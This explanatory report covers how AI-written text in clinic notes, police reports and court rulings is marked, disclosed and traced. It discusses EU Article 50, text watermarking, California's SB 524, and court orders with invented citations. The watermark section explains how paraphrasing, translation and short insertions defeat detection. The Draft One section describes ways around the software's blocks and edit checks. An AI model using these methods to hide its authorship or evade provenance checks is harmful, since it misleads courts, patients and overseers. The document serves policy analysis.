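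A vendor might try to rely on an exemption for business applications. It lets providers leave out marks only if the output is strictly technical, no one will see it except a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organizations, and nobody intends to share it outside those organizations. A clinic note would probably not meet the last condition, since hospitals send notes to other hospitals, insurers and patients.

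The EU's rules don't require software to mark its output if it only extracts and structures data for internal analysis, but HL7's guide requires an AIAST label on such data.

Article 50(2) also doesn't require the mark to show which part of a text came from AI. Text that mixes human and AI writing counts as synthetic content, and providers don't have to record its history. A vendor could comply with a mark showing only that AI had generated or manipulated the example note.

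### Human review and the visible label

Under Article 50(4), a deployer need not disclose AI text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exception covers most records that are produced carefully.

The European Commission requires the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and to examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking its facts. A spelling check or a quick approval isn't enough. If anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the sign-off, the exception no longer applies. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find out who holds it.

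A signed clinic note needs no visible label, whether or not anyone reviewed it, because the clinic doesn't publish it. Text counts as published only if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated readers can access it. Only the vendor's marking duty applies to the note.

A court ruling on a public website is published text, and the guidelines count the administration of justice as a matter of public interest. The court doesn't have to disclose that AI drafted a ruling if a judge checked it properly and the court takes responsibility for publishing it. It does have to disclose the AI's role if the judge signed without reading the ruling, or if a clerk had a chatbot rewrite the reasoning after the judge approved it.

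Whether the AI Act requires disclosure of AI-written text in an encyclopedia depends on who adds it. The Act's duties for deployers don't apply to people using AI for purely personal, non-professional activities, so a volunteer who adds an AI-written paragraph to an article on vaccines in their spare time would have no duty to disclose it. Neither would a website that only hosts what others write. A public relations firm that used AI to edit the same article for a client would be a deployer. So would a commercial encyclopedia whose paid editors used AI, but it could rely on the human review exception.

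| Record | Must the AI provider mark its output? | Must anyone disclose the AI's role to readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed clinic note | Probably | No, because nobody publishes it |
| Published court ruling | Yes | Only if the human review was inadequate |
| Encyclopedia article by a volunteer | Yes | No |

The provider's duty has no exception for human review, so a ruling can contain a machine-readable mark from its AI draft without having a visible label. This seems reasonable, since the judge's review doesn't change who produced the words.

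But readers usually can't tell why a label is missing. A person may have written the text, an AI may have written it and a person checked it, or the publisher may have ignored the law.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The law doesn't specify how to mark text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, offers a voluntary way to comply. Six independent experts led the drafting. Signing the code doesn't prove that a company complies, but regulators will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that their methods are adequate.

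The Code separates text by how it is stored. "Containerised" text is in a structured file, such as a PDF or Word document, that can hold metadata (information about the file). "Free-form" text is a bare sequence of characters, such as a reply in a chat window.

| AI output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Long text in a PDF or Word file | Yes | Yes |
| Short text in a PDF or Word file | Yes | No |
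| Long free-form text | No | Yes |
| Short free-form text | No | No |

"Short" means under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The eight-word example note would get signed metadata if the scribe exported it as a PDF. In a plain text box it would get no mark, and the vendor would still be following the Code.

The boundary between containerised and free-form text isn't always clear. The Code's glossary lists text inside HTML files as an example of the first and text shown on a website as an example of the second, but web pages are HTML files. A vendor whose scribe runs in a browser could reasonably classify its text as either.

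The Code states that free-form text can't carry metadata. This conflicts with C2PA's method of hiding a manifest in invisible characters, which the Unicode Consortium has opposed. Metadata must be digitally signed and, where the system has access to the time, time-stamped. Signatories promise to make their best efforts to preserve metadata already on a file that their AI system processes. They must also prohibit users from deliberately removing it, though open-source providers need only tell users about good practice. The Code doesn't require the hospital's record system to preserve anything when it exports a note.

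Signatories have to offer a free way of checking for their marks, although smaller companies can charge heavy users. For watermarks in free-form text, signatories may limit checking to verified experts, because the results can be misleading. The Code's examples of such experts include regulators, police, journalists and researchers. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't mention judges, hospitals or encyclopedia editors.

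Someone who does get access can request a signed copy of the result, with a time-stamp and a hash of the text, which could be useful in court. They may have to try several companies' detectors, since signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work together. The Code makes detection from style alone optional because its drafters didn't think the technology was mature enough.

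The Code offers deployers an icon with the letters "AI", plus the word "generated" or "modified". Deployers can label just the AI-written part of a text. Publishers relying on the human review exception need a written policy and a named person or organization with editorial responsibility, unless they are media companies that already follow editorial standards. Publishers don't have to document each review, so a court could rely on the exception for a ruling without any record that someone checked it.

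### Who signed, and when the duties began

According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organizations had signed by 18 November, 103 of them for the providers' section. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Corti, a Danish company that makes AI for healthcare. Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI aren't on the list. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts and isn't a court of law, signed the deployers' section.

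Lawmakers delayed one of the duties for existing systems. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Cooley, another law firm, reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July, six days before Article 50 began to apply.

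| Duty | New systems | Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marks and detection, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclosure of published AI text, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* web page suggests that the delay covers deployers too, but the guidelines limit it to marking and detection. Neither duty applies to text generated and published before August 2026. An old AI draft still needs a label if someone publishes it now, unless the human review exception applies.

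A clinic note that an older AI scribe drafted in October 2026 could therefore lawfully have no mark, as could every note from the previous years of AI scribing. Even if every vendor obeys the law, a missing mark in a European record will not be good evidence of human authorship for a long time.

### How a text watermark works

The watermark the Code asks for must be in the words themselves. A well-known method is the "green list", which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland introduced in 2023.

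A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one, partly at random. To keep the example simple, suppose that each token is a whole word. The watermarking software then adds these steps:

1. It combines the previous word with a secret key to produce a random-looking number.
2. It uses this number to put a fixed share of the vocabulary, say a quarter, on a green list. The list changes whenever the previous word changes.
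3. It raises the probabilities of the words on the list, and the model picks its next word as usual.

Suppose the scribe has written "The patient" and could continue with "reports", "describes" or "mentions". If only "describes" is on the green list, the software makes that word more likely. A reader wouldn't notice anything odd, because all three words fit the sentence.

A detector with the same key can rebuild the list for each word and count how many words are on their lists. It doesn't need the AI draft or the model. The standard score is

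$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where T is the number of words, g is the number on their green lists, and γ is the share expected by chance. The numerator is how many more green words the text has than expected. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference.

If γ = 0.25 and the watermark is strong enough that half the AI's words are on their green lists, a 200-word passage by the AI will contain about 100 green words, compared with 50 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.1, so the excess of 50 words gives z = 50 / 6.1 = 8.2.

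The same calculation for shorter or partly rewritten text gives much lower scores:

| Text | Words | On the list | z | Chance that ordinary text scores this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft, unedited | 200 | 100 | 8.2 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| Half the words replaced with ordinary ones | 200 | 75 | 4.1 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| One AI sentence | 20 | 10 | 2.6 | About 1 in 72 |
| "Follow-up in three months." | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | About 1 in 4 |

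A watermark can flag a long passage as AI-written, but it can't establish who wrote a single sentence. If a clinician typed a note of 40 sentences, each 20 words long, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one sentence scored 2.6 or higher. The same cutoff would also miss about 41% of the AI's sentences, because they would happen to have fewer than ten green words.

Medical text is harder still to watermark, because the software can only influence the choice of word where several words are plausible. Suppose the model gives "BID" (twice a day) a 99.9% probability of being the next word, and "BID" isn't on the list. A typical boost multiplies the odds of the listed words by about seven, so the model would still write "BID" more than 99% of the time. This is good for the patient, since a watermark shouldn't change how often someone takes a drug, but doses and drug names therefore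 carry almost no signal.

If only 35% of the words in a factual 200-word note were on their lists, the score would be 3.3. Reaching 4, a common threshold for flagging a text, would take about 300 words. This helps explain why the Code describes watermarks at 200 tokens as having only "a basic level of reliability".

### What happens when people edit the text

Ordinary editing shouldn't remove a watermark from a long note. Each changed word can affect the score twice, because it also determines the next word's list. Even so, changing 9% of the words, as in the median note of the UC Davis pilot, would lower the score of the 200-word example only from 8.2 to about 6.7.

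For the same reason, it matters where the edits are. The table's score of 4.1 is about right if the clinician rewrites one half of the note and leaves the other half alone. If the clinician instead changes about half the words at random, only about a quarter of the words are unchanged and still follow the same word as before. The score then drops to about 2.0, which ordinary text reaches roughly 2% of the time.

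Printing or faxing a document destroys its C2PA manifest but not its watermark, because the words stay the same. But if a doctor pastes one 20-word AI sentence into 180 words of their own, the whole note scores only about 0.8. Software could score each sentence separately, but that would cause the false-alarm problem described above.

These calculations assume a simplified watermark. In a 2023 follow-up experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people heavily paraphrase watermarked text. The detector could still find the watermark, but it needed about 800 tokens on average at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. People who paraphrase tend to leave some of the original phrases intact, so evidence of the watermark accumulates over a long text. A typical paragraph in a medical note is much shorter than 800 tokens.

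The best-known watermark in commercial use is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in 2024 and Google uses in its Gemini models. It chooses words by tournament rather than with a green list. The software draws several candidate words from the model, compares them using secret scores that depend on the preceding words, and puts the winner into the text. A detector later checks whether the words score higher than expected by chance.

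SynthID-Text has similar weaknesses. According to Google's documentation, it is less effective on factual answers, and thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. A 2025 study by Xia Han and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, made the watermark significantly harder to detect.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about text watermarks in general, warning that detection gets worse on short text and that error rates may be too high for many uses. The report limits its main analysis to images, audio and video, partly because marking is more reliable there. Someone who tries to remove a text watermark can often succeed.

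The Code nevertheless counts paraphrasing and translation among the typical operations that marks should survive, as far as is technically feasible. The rules leave a gap for translation. A hospital might use software to translate an AI-written German discharge summary into French. Almost all the words would change, so a green-list watermark in the German text would be lost. The guidelines treat AI translations as exempt from marking, so the translation software wouldn't have to add a new one. Signed metadata in a PDF of the summary could survive if the translation software preserved it.

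For a question about one sentence, a stored copy of the AI's output would be much more useful than a watermark. The Code calls this logging and makes it optional. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the Code's first draft would have required it "where necessary". A log could show that the scribe wrote both "Follow-up in three months" and "one pump", even if the hospital had deleted its own copy of the draft. But the vendor would then hold patients' medical information. The Code requires that any such logs be kept only for a limited time and gives users control over how long.

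## Police reports drafted by AI and California's disclosure law

Since 1 January 2026, California has required any police department that uses AI to write a report to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, lets AI companies decide whether to log what their systems write.

The law, Senate Bill 524 (SB 524), covers any AI tool that drafts reports from recordings or dictation. Its sponsor was mainly worried about Draft One, an add-on that Axon sells for its body cameras. Axon makes the Taser and is the leading US supplier of police body cameras.

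### From body camera to report

Draft One uses only the audio from an officer's camera. When the officer stops recording, software transcribes the audio, and about five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The civil liberties group ACLU (2024) reported that Draft One used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn the transcript into a first-person narrative.

According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident and the seriousness of any charge, and chooses a length of between about 200 and 800 words. The software then suggests details that the transcript seems to lack, and the officer can type or speak them before the software writes the draft.

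A transcript contains only speech, so Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see during a call. Where the software still lacks information, it leaves a bracketed placeholder that begins with "INSERT". The officer has to fill in or delete every placeholder before submitting the report.

Departments can turn on two further safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences in the draft, such as a claim about a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks submission until the officer removes them. The other requires the officer to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. At the 10% setting, an officer must change 30 words of a 300-word draft. Text that fills a gap counts, so the officer could meet the requirement by adding a 30-word description of a car, without reading the rest of the draft.

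By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest, but departments can allow both. If the software blocks a request and the officer then reclassifies the incident to get a draft, the audit trail shows the change.

Before submitting the report, the officer types their name under a statement. In Axon's default wording, the officer attests that they have reviewed the report, believe it accurately represents "my recollection", and are willing to testify to its accuracy. An officer can copy up to half of the text in short pieces before the statement appears.

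Some errors in AI-written police reports are easy to catch. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts how a report in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, were more concerned about errors "so small that they will be missed in review", according to the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024).

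Draft One is supposed to save officers time, but careful review also takes time. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for California legislators, cites the only randomized trial of the time savings, which found no measurable difference. The committee attributes this to officers still having to review and edit the drafts.

### What depends on the report

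A police report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges, and judges use it to decide whether to release someone before trial. The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored SB 524, told legislators that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports and do no investigation of their own. The association isn't neutral on this point, because public defenders represent the people those prosecutors charge.

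Most criminal cases in the US end in a guilty plea, so no one may ever question the officer in court. A defendant considering a plea offer has to guess how a judge or jury would react to the report, so an error in it can affect the outcome without a trial.

An officer may testify at trial months after the incident, having reread the report to prepare. The defence lawyer looks for differences between the testimony and the report, because an officer who contradicts their own earlier account is less believable. This comparison is less useful if AI wrote the report, since the officer may contradict it only because they missed a mistake in the draft, or agree with it only because they learned the AI's version of events by rereading it.

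Fortune (2024) reported that an Oklahoma City police sergeant praised an AI draft because it included another officer's mention of the color of the suspects' car, which he didn't remember hearing. The detail could be right and help the investigation, but it isn't the sergeant's recollection, which is what Axon's default statement would have him sign for. If a lawyer asked how he knew the color, he would have to refer to the recording or the draft.

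### A draft that disappeared by design

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither its original draft nor any later version. Once an officer had pasted the text into a report and closed the window, nothing showed which parts the AI had written. An Axon product manager had told police customers that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design" because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for them or for prosecutors.

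Some departments couldn't find out which reports had involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "Draft One". When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request, an Axon representative told them that the company tracked AI-assisted reports internally, then exported the list.

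Another Axon employee defended not saving drafts by comparing Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report they are typing. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, while a typed report has one. EFF's argument is stronger when applied to the AI's draft, which is the only direct evidence of what the software contributed, while Axon's comparison is more reasonable for the officer's later edits.

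Legislators read a very different description that same month. The committee's analysis reprinted the Public Defenders Association's argument that everything the bill required was "available within the Draft One software" and needed only a change of settings. The bill's author, State Senator Jesse Arreguín, had listed the disclosure, the audit trail and the saving of audio and video as existing features, but not the saving of drafts. Zur's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final Assembly vote in September, repeated both statements.

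Arreguín's account was more accurate. After the governor signed the bill in October 2025, a Fresno police spokesperson told the public radio station KVPR that Draft One already produced the disclosure, the officer's acknowledgement and the audit trail. The department was still working with Axon on a way to store the first draft, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*. Axon told the station it was committed to complying with the law.

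Axon scheduled the missing feature for December 2025, weeks before the law took effect. Draft One can now store the original draft, and authorized staff can download it as a text file, but the setting is off until a department turns it on. The software still doesn't save the versions an officer produces while editing. Axon's guide also describes a usage report covering all of a department's officers, which EFF hadn't found in 2025.

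### What the enacted law requires

Legislators changed SB 524 considerably before passing it, and some descriptions of the law still contain duties that they removed. AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces the enacted text, which differs from earlier versions in three important ways:

| Duty | Enacted law | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | On each page or within the body of the text | On each page |
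| Drafts to keep | The first AI draft | All drafts before the final report |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and any footage used | Also who changed the report |

The bill as introduced required agencies to keep every draft, according to LegiPlex (2025). The Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), which lobbies for police unions, told KVPR that it had pushed to narrow the bill. LCW, a California law firm, overstates the law by saying it requires agencies to keep all drafts and record who made edits. A defence lawyer who relied on that summary might ask for records that don't exist.

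The disclosure must name every AI program used and include a fixed sentence: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The disclosure therefore applies to the whole report, however little of it AI wrote.

The officer who prepared the report must sign it, verifying that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct. SB 524 doesn't define what counts as a review. It also doesn't require people who copy AI-written text from the report into another document, such as a prosecutor preparing a charging document, to mark that text as AI-written.

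The agency must keep the first draft and the audit trail for as long as it keeps the report. One Axon setting deletes a draft when the agency deletes the footage behind it, which would break the law if the agency kept the report longer than the footage. Axon tells agencies in that position not to use the setting. In Axon's own records system, redacting a narrative under a partial sealing order deletes the whole draft, so a California agency would have to download a copy first.

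Under SB 524, only the signed report is an "officer's statement", not the draft. This protects an officer who corrects a bad draft, because a lawyer can't present the AI's deleted mistake as something the officer said. The rule may also make drafts harder for the defence to obtain. California prosecutors must give the defence relevant written statements by the witnesses they intend to call, and a prosecutor could now argue that an AI draft isn't one. The defence would still be entitled to a draft that helped the defendant, such as one that contradicted the signed report. SB 524 has no rule about when the defence can see the draft and sets no penalty for failing to keep it.

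The law bars vendors from selling, sharing or otherwise using the information police give them, except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. But vendors may access the data for troubleshooting, reducing bias, improving accuracy or "system refinement". The law doesn't define "system refinement", and a vendor might argue that it covers training a new model on the reports.

SB 524 applies to AI that drafts narratives from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. PORAC warned that the bill could cover spell-checkers, but this definition appears to exclude them. It also seems to exclude cases where an officer types notes into an ordinary chatbot and pastes the result into a report.

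Utah passed SB 180 the same year. According to EFF, it requires a disclaimer on reports that contain AI-generated text and an officer's certification that they checked the report for accuracy. California has similar requirements but also requires police to keep the AI draft, which is the only one of these requirements that can help a reader tell the AI's words from the officer's.

### Comparing the draft with the report

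Suppose a California officer questions a driver after a minor collision. The officer asks whether the driver has been drinking. The driver answers, "Yeah, yeah, look, he came out of nowhere." Draft One produces this:

> The driver admitted drinking before the collision. [INSERT: signs of impairment]

The officer edits it and signs:

> The driver admitted drinking two beers before the collision. His eyes were bloodshot.

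The driver's lawyer obtains both versions and runs a diff, the word-by-word comparison that researchers used on clinic notes at UC Irvine.

| Words in the signed report | Origin according to the diff | What the lawyer could ask the officer |
|---|---|---|
| "admitted drinking" | The AI draft | Did you hear an admission, or only "yeah"? |
| "two beers" | Added after the draft | Where did the number come from? |
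| "His eyes were bloodshot" | Added in place of a gap | Would you have mentioned this without the prompt? |

In its 2025 investigation, EFF raised the problem in the first row. People often say "yeah" to show that they are listening, and a language model could turn that into a confession. The lawyer can check the sentence against the recording, which the audit trail identifies. However, SB 524 requires the trail to identify the footage but does not require the agency to keep it. If the footage is gone, the draft shows that the AI worded the admission but not whether the driver made one.

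The last row shows that a gap can influence what an officer writes. The software prompted the officer for signs of impairment, and the officer supplied one. The observation may be accurate, but the lawyer could reasonably suggest that the form of the question encouraged it.

The diff would be misleading if the officer had typed "two beers, bloodshot eyes" into the details box before generating the draft. Draft One works such notes into its narrative and doesn't store them. The first draft might then be identical to the signed report, and the lawyer would conclude that the AI had written everything. The audit trail would show that the officer had added details, but not what they were. Doctors who dictate their findings to an ambient scribe create the same problem, but the recording contains their words.

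The lawyer also can't see anything that happened between the draft and the signature. If the officer first wrote "one beer" and changed it to "two beers" after talking to a supervisor, the two saved versions would be the same as if the officer had written "two beers" immediately. A department's own records system might log edits with names and times, but SB 524 doesn't require it to.

A similar problem arises if the officer discards one AI draft and generates another. SB 524 requires the agency to keep the "first draft created", which seems to mean the discarded one. Axon describes the saved draft as the version an officer reviews before inserting it into the report, which could mean the second. If the driver denied drinking in the first draft and admitted it in the second, the difference would matter a great deal to the defence.

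### Who answers for a false sentence

An officer who signs a report is responsible for all of it, including the sentences AI wrote. Before Axon began saving drafts, an officer accused of lying could blame the software, and nobody could prove otherwise. EFF argued that this could help dishonest officers, since police departments punish official dishonesty severely but might be more lenient about an AI error.

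A saved draft makes that excuse harder. In the example, the officer couldn't easily blame the AI for "two beers" because the phrase isn't in the draft. The officer could show that the AI wrote "admitted drinking", but had signed a statement that it was true.

Whether an AI or the officer wrote a false statement could affect more than discipline. If an officer puts a false statement in a search warrant application, US courts consider whether the officer did so knowingly or recklessly, and an honest mistake counts for much less. A false sentence looks more like a mistake if an AI wrote it and the officer overlooked it than if the officer typed it. But signing without reading might itself be reckless, and a draft the officer never changed would be some evidence, though not proof, that the officer didn't read it.

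### Since the law took effect

There is little public evidence of how well California's police departments comply with the law or how the state's courts treat AI drafts. Interest in the technology continues despite the law. In July 2026, San Diego's police asked companies for information about AI report-writing programs (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*).

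Some prosecutors have gone further than legislators. The prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any police narrative written with AI help. This policy avoids the need to determine who wrote which sentence, but it relies on officers to admit that they used AI.

In November 2026, a judge in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a man suspected of drunk driving. The judge said the AI-generated police report made it impossible to determine probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the man had committed the crime (Hatchett, 2026, *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*). *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) connects the decision to a disclosure that AI had helped write the report.

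The tool was apparently Truleo, a competitor to Draft One, according to *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (2026) from Focal News, a small local outlet. Focal News also describes the charges as dismissed, but ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) reports that the judge didn't rule out the case returning to court.

In arguing against SB 524, PORAC had warned that a disclosure could make a report seem less reliable regardless of how carefully the officer had edited it. The Arizona decision gives that warning some support, although it is only one case from another state. A disclosure that covers a whole report does not let a judge distinguish an officer's own observation of a driver from a sentence the AI inferred. A judge who could compare the report with the AI draft could set aside only the doubtful sentences,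 but judges often have to decide whether to release a defendant before anyone has requested the draft.

Prosecutors in the same county reacted within weeks. Grigg (2026) reported on 24 November, in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their written narratives.

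## Court orders and filings containing AI errors

Judges can also sign text that AI helped to write. On 23 July 2025, two US federal judges in unrelated cases withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations and other false statements. Three months later, both admitted that someone in their chambers had used a chatbot.

A court ruling is an unusual record because other courts rely on its reasoning as well as its result. An appeals court's ruling binds the courts below it, and lawyers cite trial judges' rulings, which bind only the parties, to persuade judges in similar cases. A federal order bears a judge's name and a date but normally doesn't show how it was drafted. Law clerks have long written first drafts without credit.

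### Two orders withdrawn on the same day

In the New Jersey case, shareholders accused the drug company CorMedix of lying about one of its products. After Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the lawsuit, CorMedix's lawyer sent him a list of mistakes in the opinion. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the opinion misdescribed three earlier cases as helping the shareholders, although the courts had dismissed all three. It also attributed quotations to decisions that didn't contain them. Two more quotations were attributed to CorMedix and its chief executive, including a claim that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", but nobody had alleged that they made either statement.

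Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. Senator Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the order's errors in a letter to Wingate (Grassley, 2025). The order named people who weren't parties, misquoted the law, and relied on declarations from four people who appeared nowhere in the case.

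Wingate replaced the order, and in a ruling on 1 August he called the errors "clerical" and wrote that "no further explanation is warranted". Grassley pointed out that a lawyer who had filed a brief with nonexistent citations in another of Wingate's cases had to explain them under oath.

Both judges gave their accounts only after Grassley wrote to them. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers had banned this, but only verbally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft from public documents in the case. In both chambers, someone put an early draft on the docket, the court's official list of filings, before the usual review and citation check.

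| Event | New Jersey | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty order appears on the docket | 30 June 2025 | 20 July 2025 |
| Opposing lawyers report errors | 22 July | 22 July |
| Judge withdraws the order | 23 July | 23 July |
| Corrected order appears | 19 August | 23 July |
| Judge admits that AI was involved | 20 October | 21 October |

The lawyers found the errors by comparing the orders with their sources, and CorMedix's lawyer didn't mention AI. Such errors don't prove that AI was used, because people make similar ones without it. Wingate's letter twice gives the wrong year in his own case number, and a footnote in Grassley's letter to Neals lists Wingate as the judge in the New Jersey case. Four nonexistent witnesses are harder to explain as human mistakes, but it still took an admission to establish that AI was involved. Neither judge identified which passages came from the chatbot.

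### What happened to the faulty text

Both judges removed the faulty orders from public view, though the clerks' offices keep copies. The text is still on both dockets because the defendants attached the orders to their filings as exhibits.

The replacements contain little sign of what happened. In a separate letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) complained that the new opinion didn't mention the withdrawn one. Neals replied by quoting footnote 13 of the new opinion, which states that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". Grassley seems to have missed the footnote, but the sentence Neals quoted mentions neither the errors nor AI.

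In Mississippi, the corrected order was stamped as filed on 20 July, although Judge Wingate signed it on 22 July, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*. It had no "CORRECTED" heading. Wingate wrote that no policy required one and that the docket recorded the replacement. But someone who received only the PDF would have to notice the mismatched dates to suspect that an earlier version existed.

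Both judges said they hid the orders because someone might cite them. In New Jersey, shareholders suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited Neals's opinion. Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* reports that Outlook's lawyers objected to "pervasive and material inaccuracies" and that the shareholders stopped relying on the opinion. This is the closest documented case to invented law passing from one ruling into another, but the lawyers stopped it before the second judge relied on the opinion.

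Neither judge mentioned the copies that legal publishers may have made. Such copies caused a problem in 2023, after Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* who had filed cases that ChatGPT invented. He attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion with a warning not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services, reproduced the full text of the fake case and added links from it to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image.

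The services now put a warning above rulings that discuss invented citations and try not to link those citations. Both have sometimes linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation. Lexis also plans to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what is wrong with it, such as a fictional quotation from a real case. This mark would be much more precise than an "AI-assisted" label, but it would only show that a citation is false and wouldn't identify who wrote it.

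In its warning, Westlaw attributes the citations to "a party or counsel" and states that they are "not attributable to the Court", which would have been false for the two withdrawn orders.

UNC Law Library found that only one other court has cited *Varghese*, a famous fake case, and that court used it as an example of the danger in a ruling disciplining a lawyer. One fake case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the two judges could have left their orders on the docket under a clear "withdrawn" heading. Mississippi's lawyers had asked Wingate to post both versions of his order.

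### How invented citations get into rulings

Many US state judges ask the winning side's lawyer to write a proposed order, then sign it. So a lawyer's unchecked AI text can become a court's ruling even if no one at the court uses AI.

Georgia has had several such cases. In June 2025, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) threw out a divorce court's order because it relied on nonexistent cases. *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) notes that a lawyer had apparently drafted the order. In June 2026, the state's Court of Appeals called it "regrettable" that another judge had signed a lawyer's draft with invented authorities, according to *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026).

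The most serious of these cases concerned Hannah Payne, who was serving life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. A judge denied her a new trial in an order that a prosecutor had largely prepared. The Supreme Court of Georgia found nine citations in the order that either didn't exist or didn't support the point they were cited for, according to the opinion in NoticeRegistry's *Payne v. State*. At the hearing, the prosecutor said she didn't believe those citations had been in the version she submitted. Nine days later, she admitted using AI to draft the order and the briefs without checking the citations. The court vacated the order and barred lawyers for either side from writing the new one.

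Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* reports that a California family court commissioner signed a pet visitation order that relied partly on two nonexistent cases. The appeals court imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyer who had cited them and warned judges to check authorities before signing orders. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reports that Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of a federal case, almost put invented citations into an order before discovering that he couldn't verify them.

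### Counting the invented citations

Damien Charlotin, who teaches at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a widely used public database of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

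The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin will probably add more cases from recent quarters. He must have added older cases late before. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at 712 in December 2025, when five or six new cases were arriving each day. Robert's figures imply that 944 cases date from before 2026, more than could have arrived at that rate by the end of the month.

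*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, counts court decisions, not filings. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It excludes other fake citations, and it can't include errors that nobody noticed or that a court chose not to mention. It also omits AI text without errors, so it can't show how common AI drafting is or how often it produces errors.

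Counts also vary by source. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, but Lexis had put its warning on only 889 and Westlaw on 797.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the 1,492 US entries in the October version of the database. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Most of the lawyers' entries (466) list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" without naming the software.

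Guessing from the type of error whether AI wrote a passage can go wrong. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, in which a lawyer's brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that section and couldn't explain where the cases came from. The court didn't determine their origin, but another database, from the company Axis Intelligence, listed the case as an AI incident, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

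### What courts have done about it

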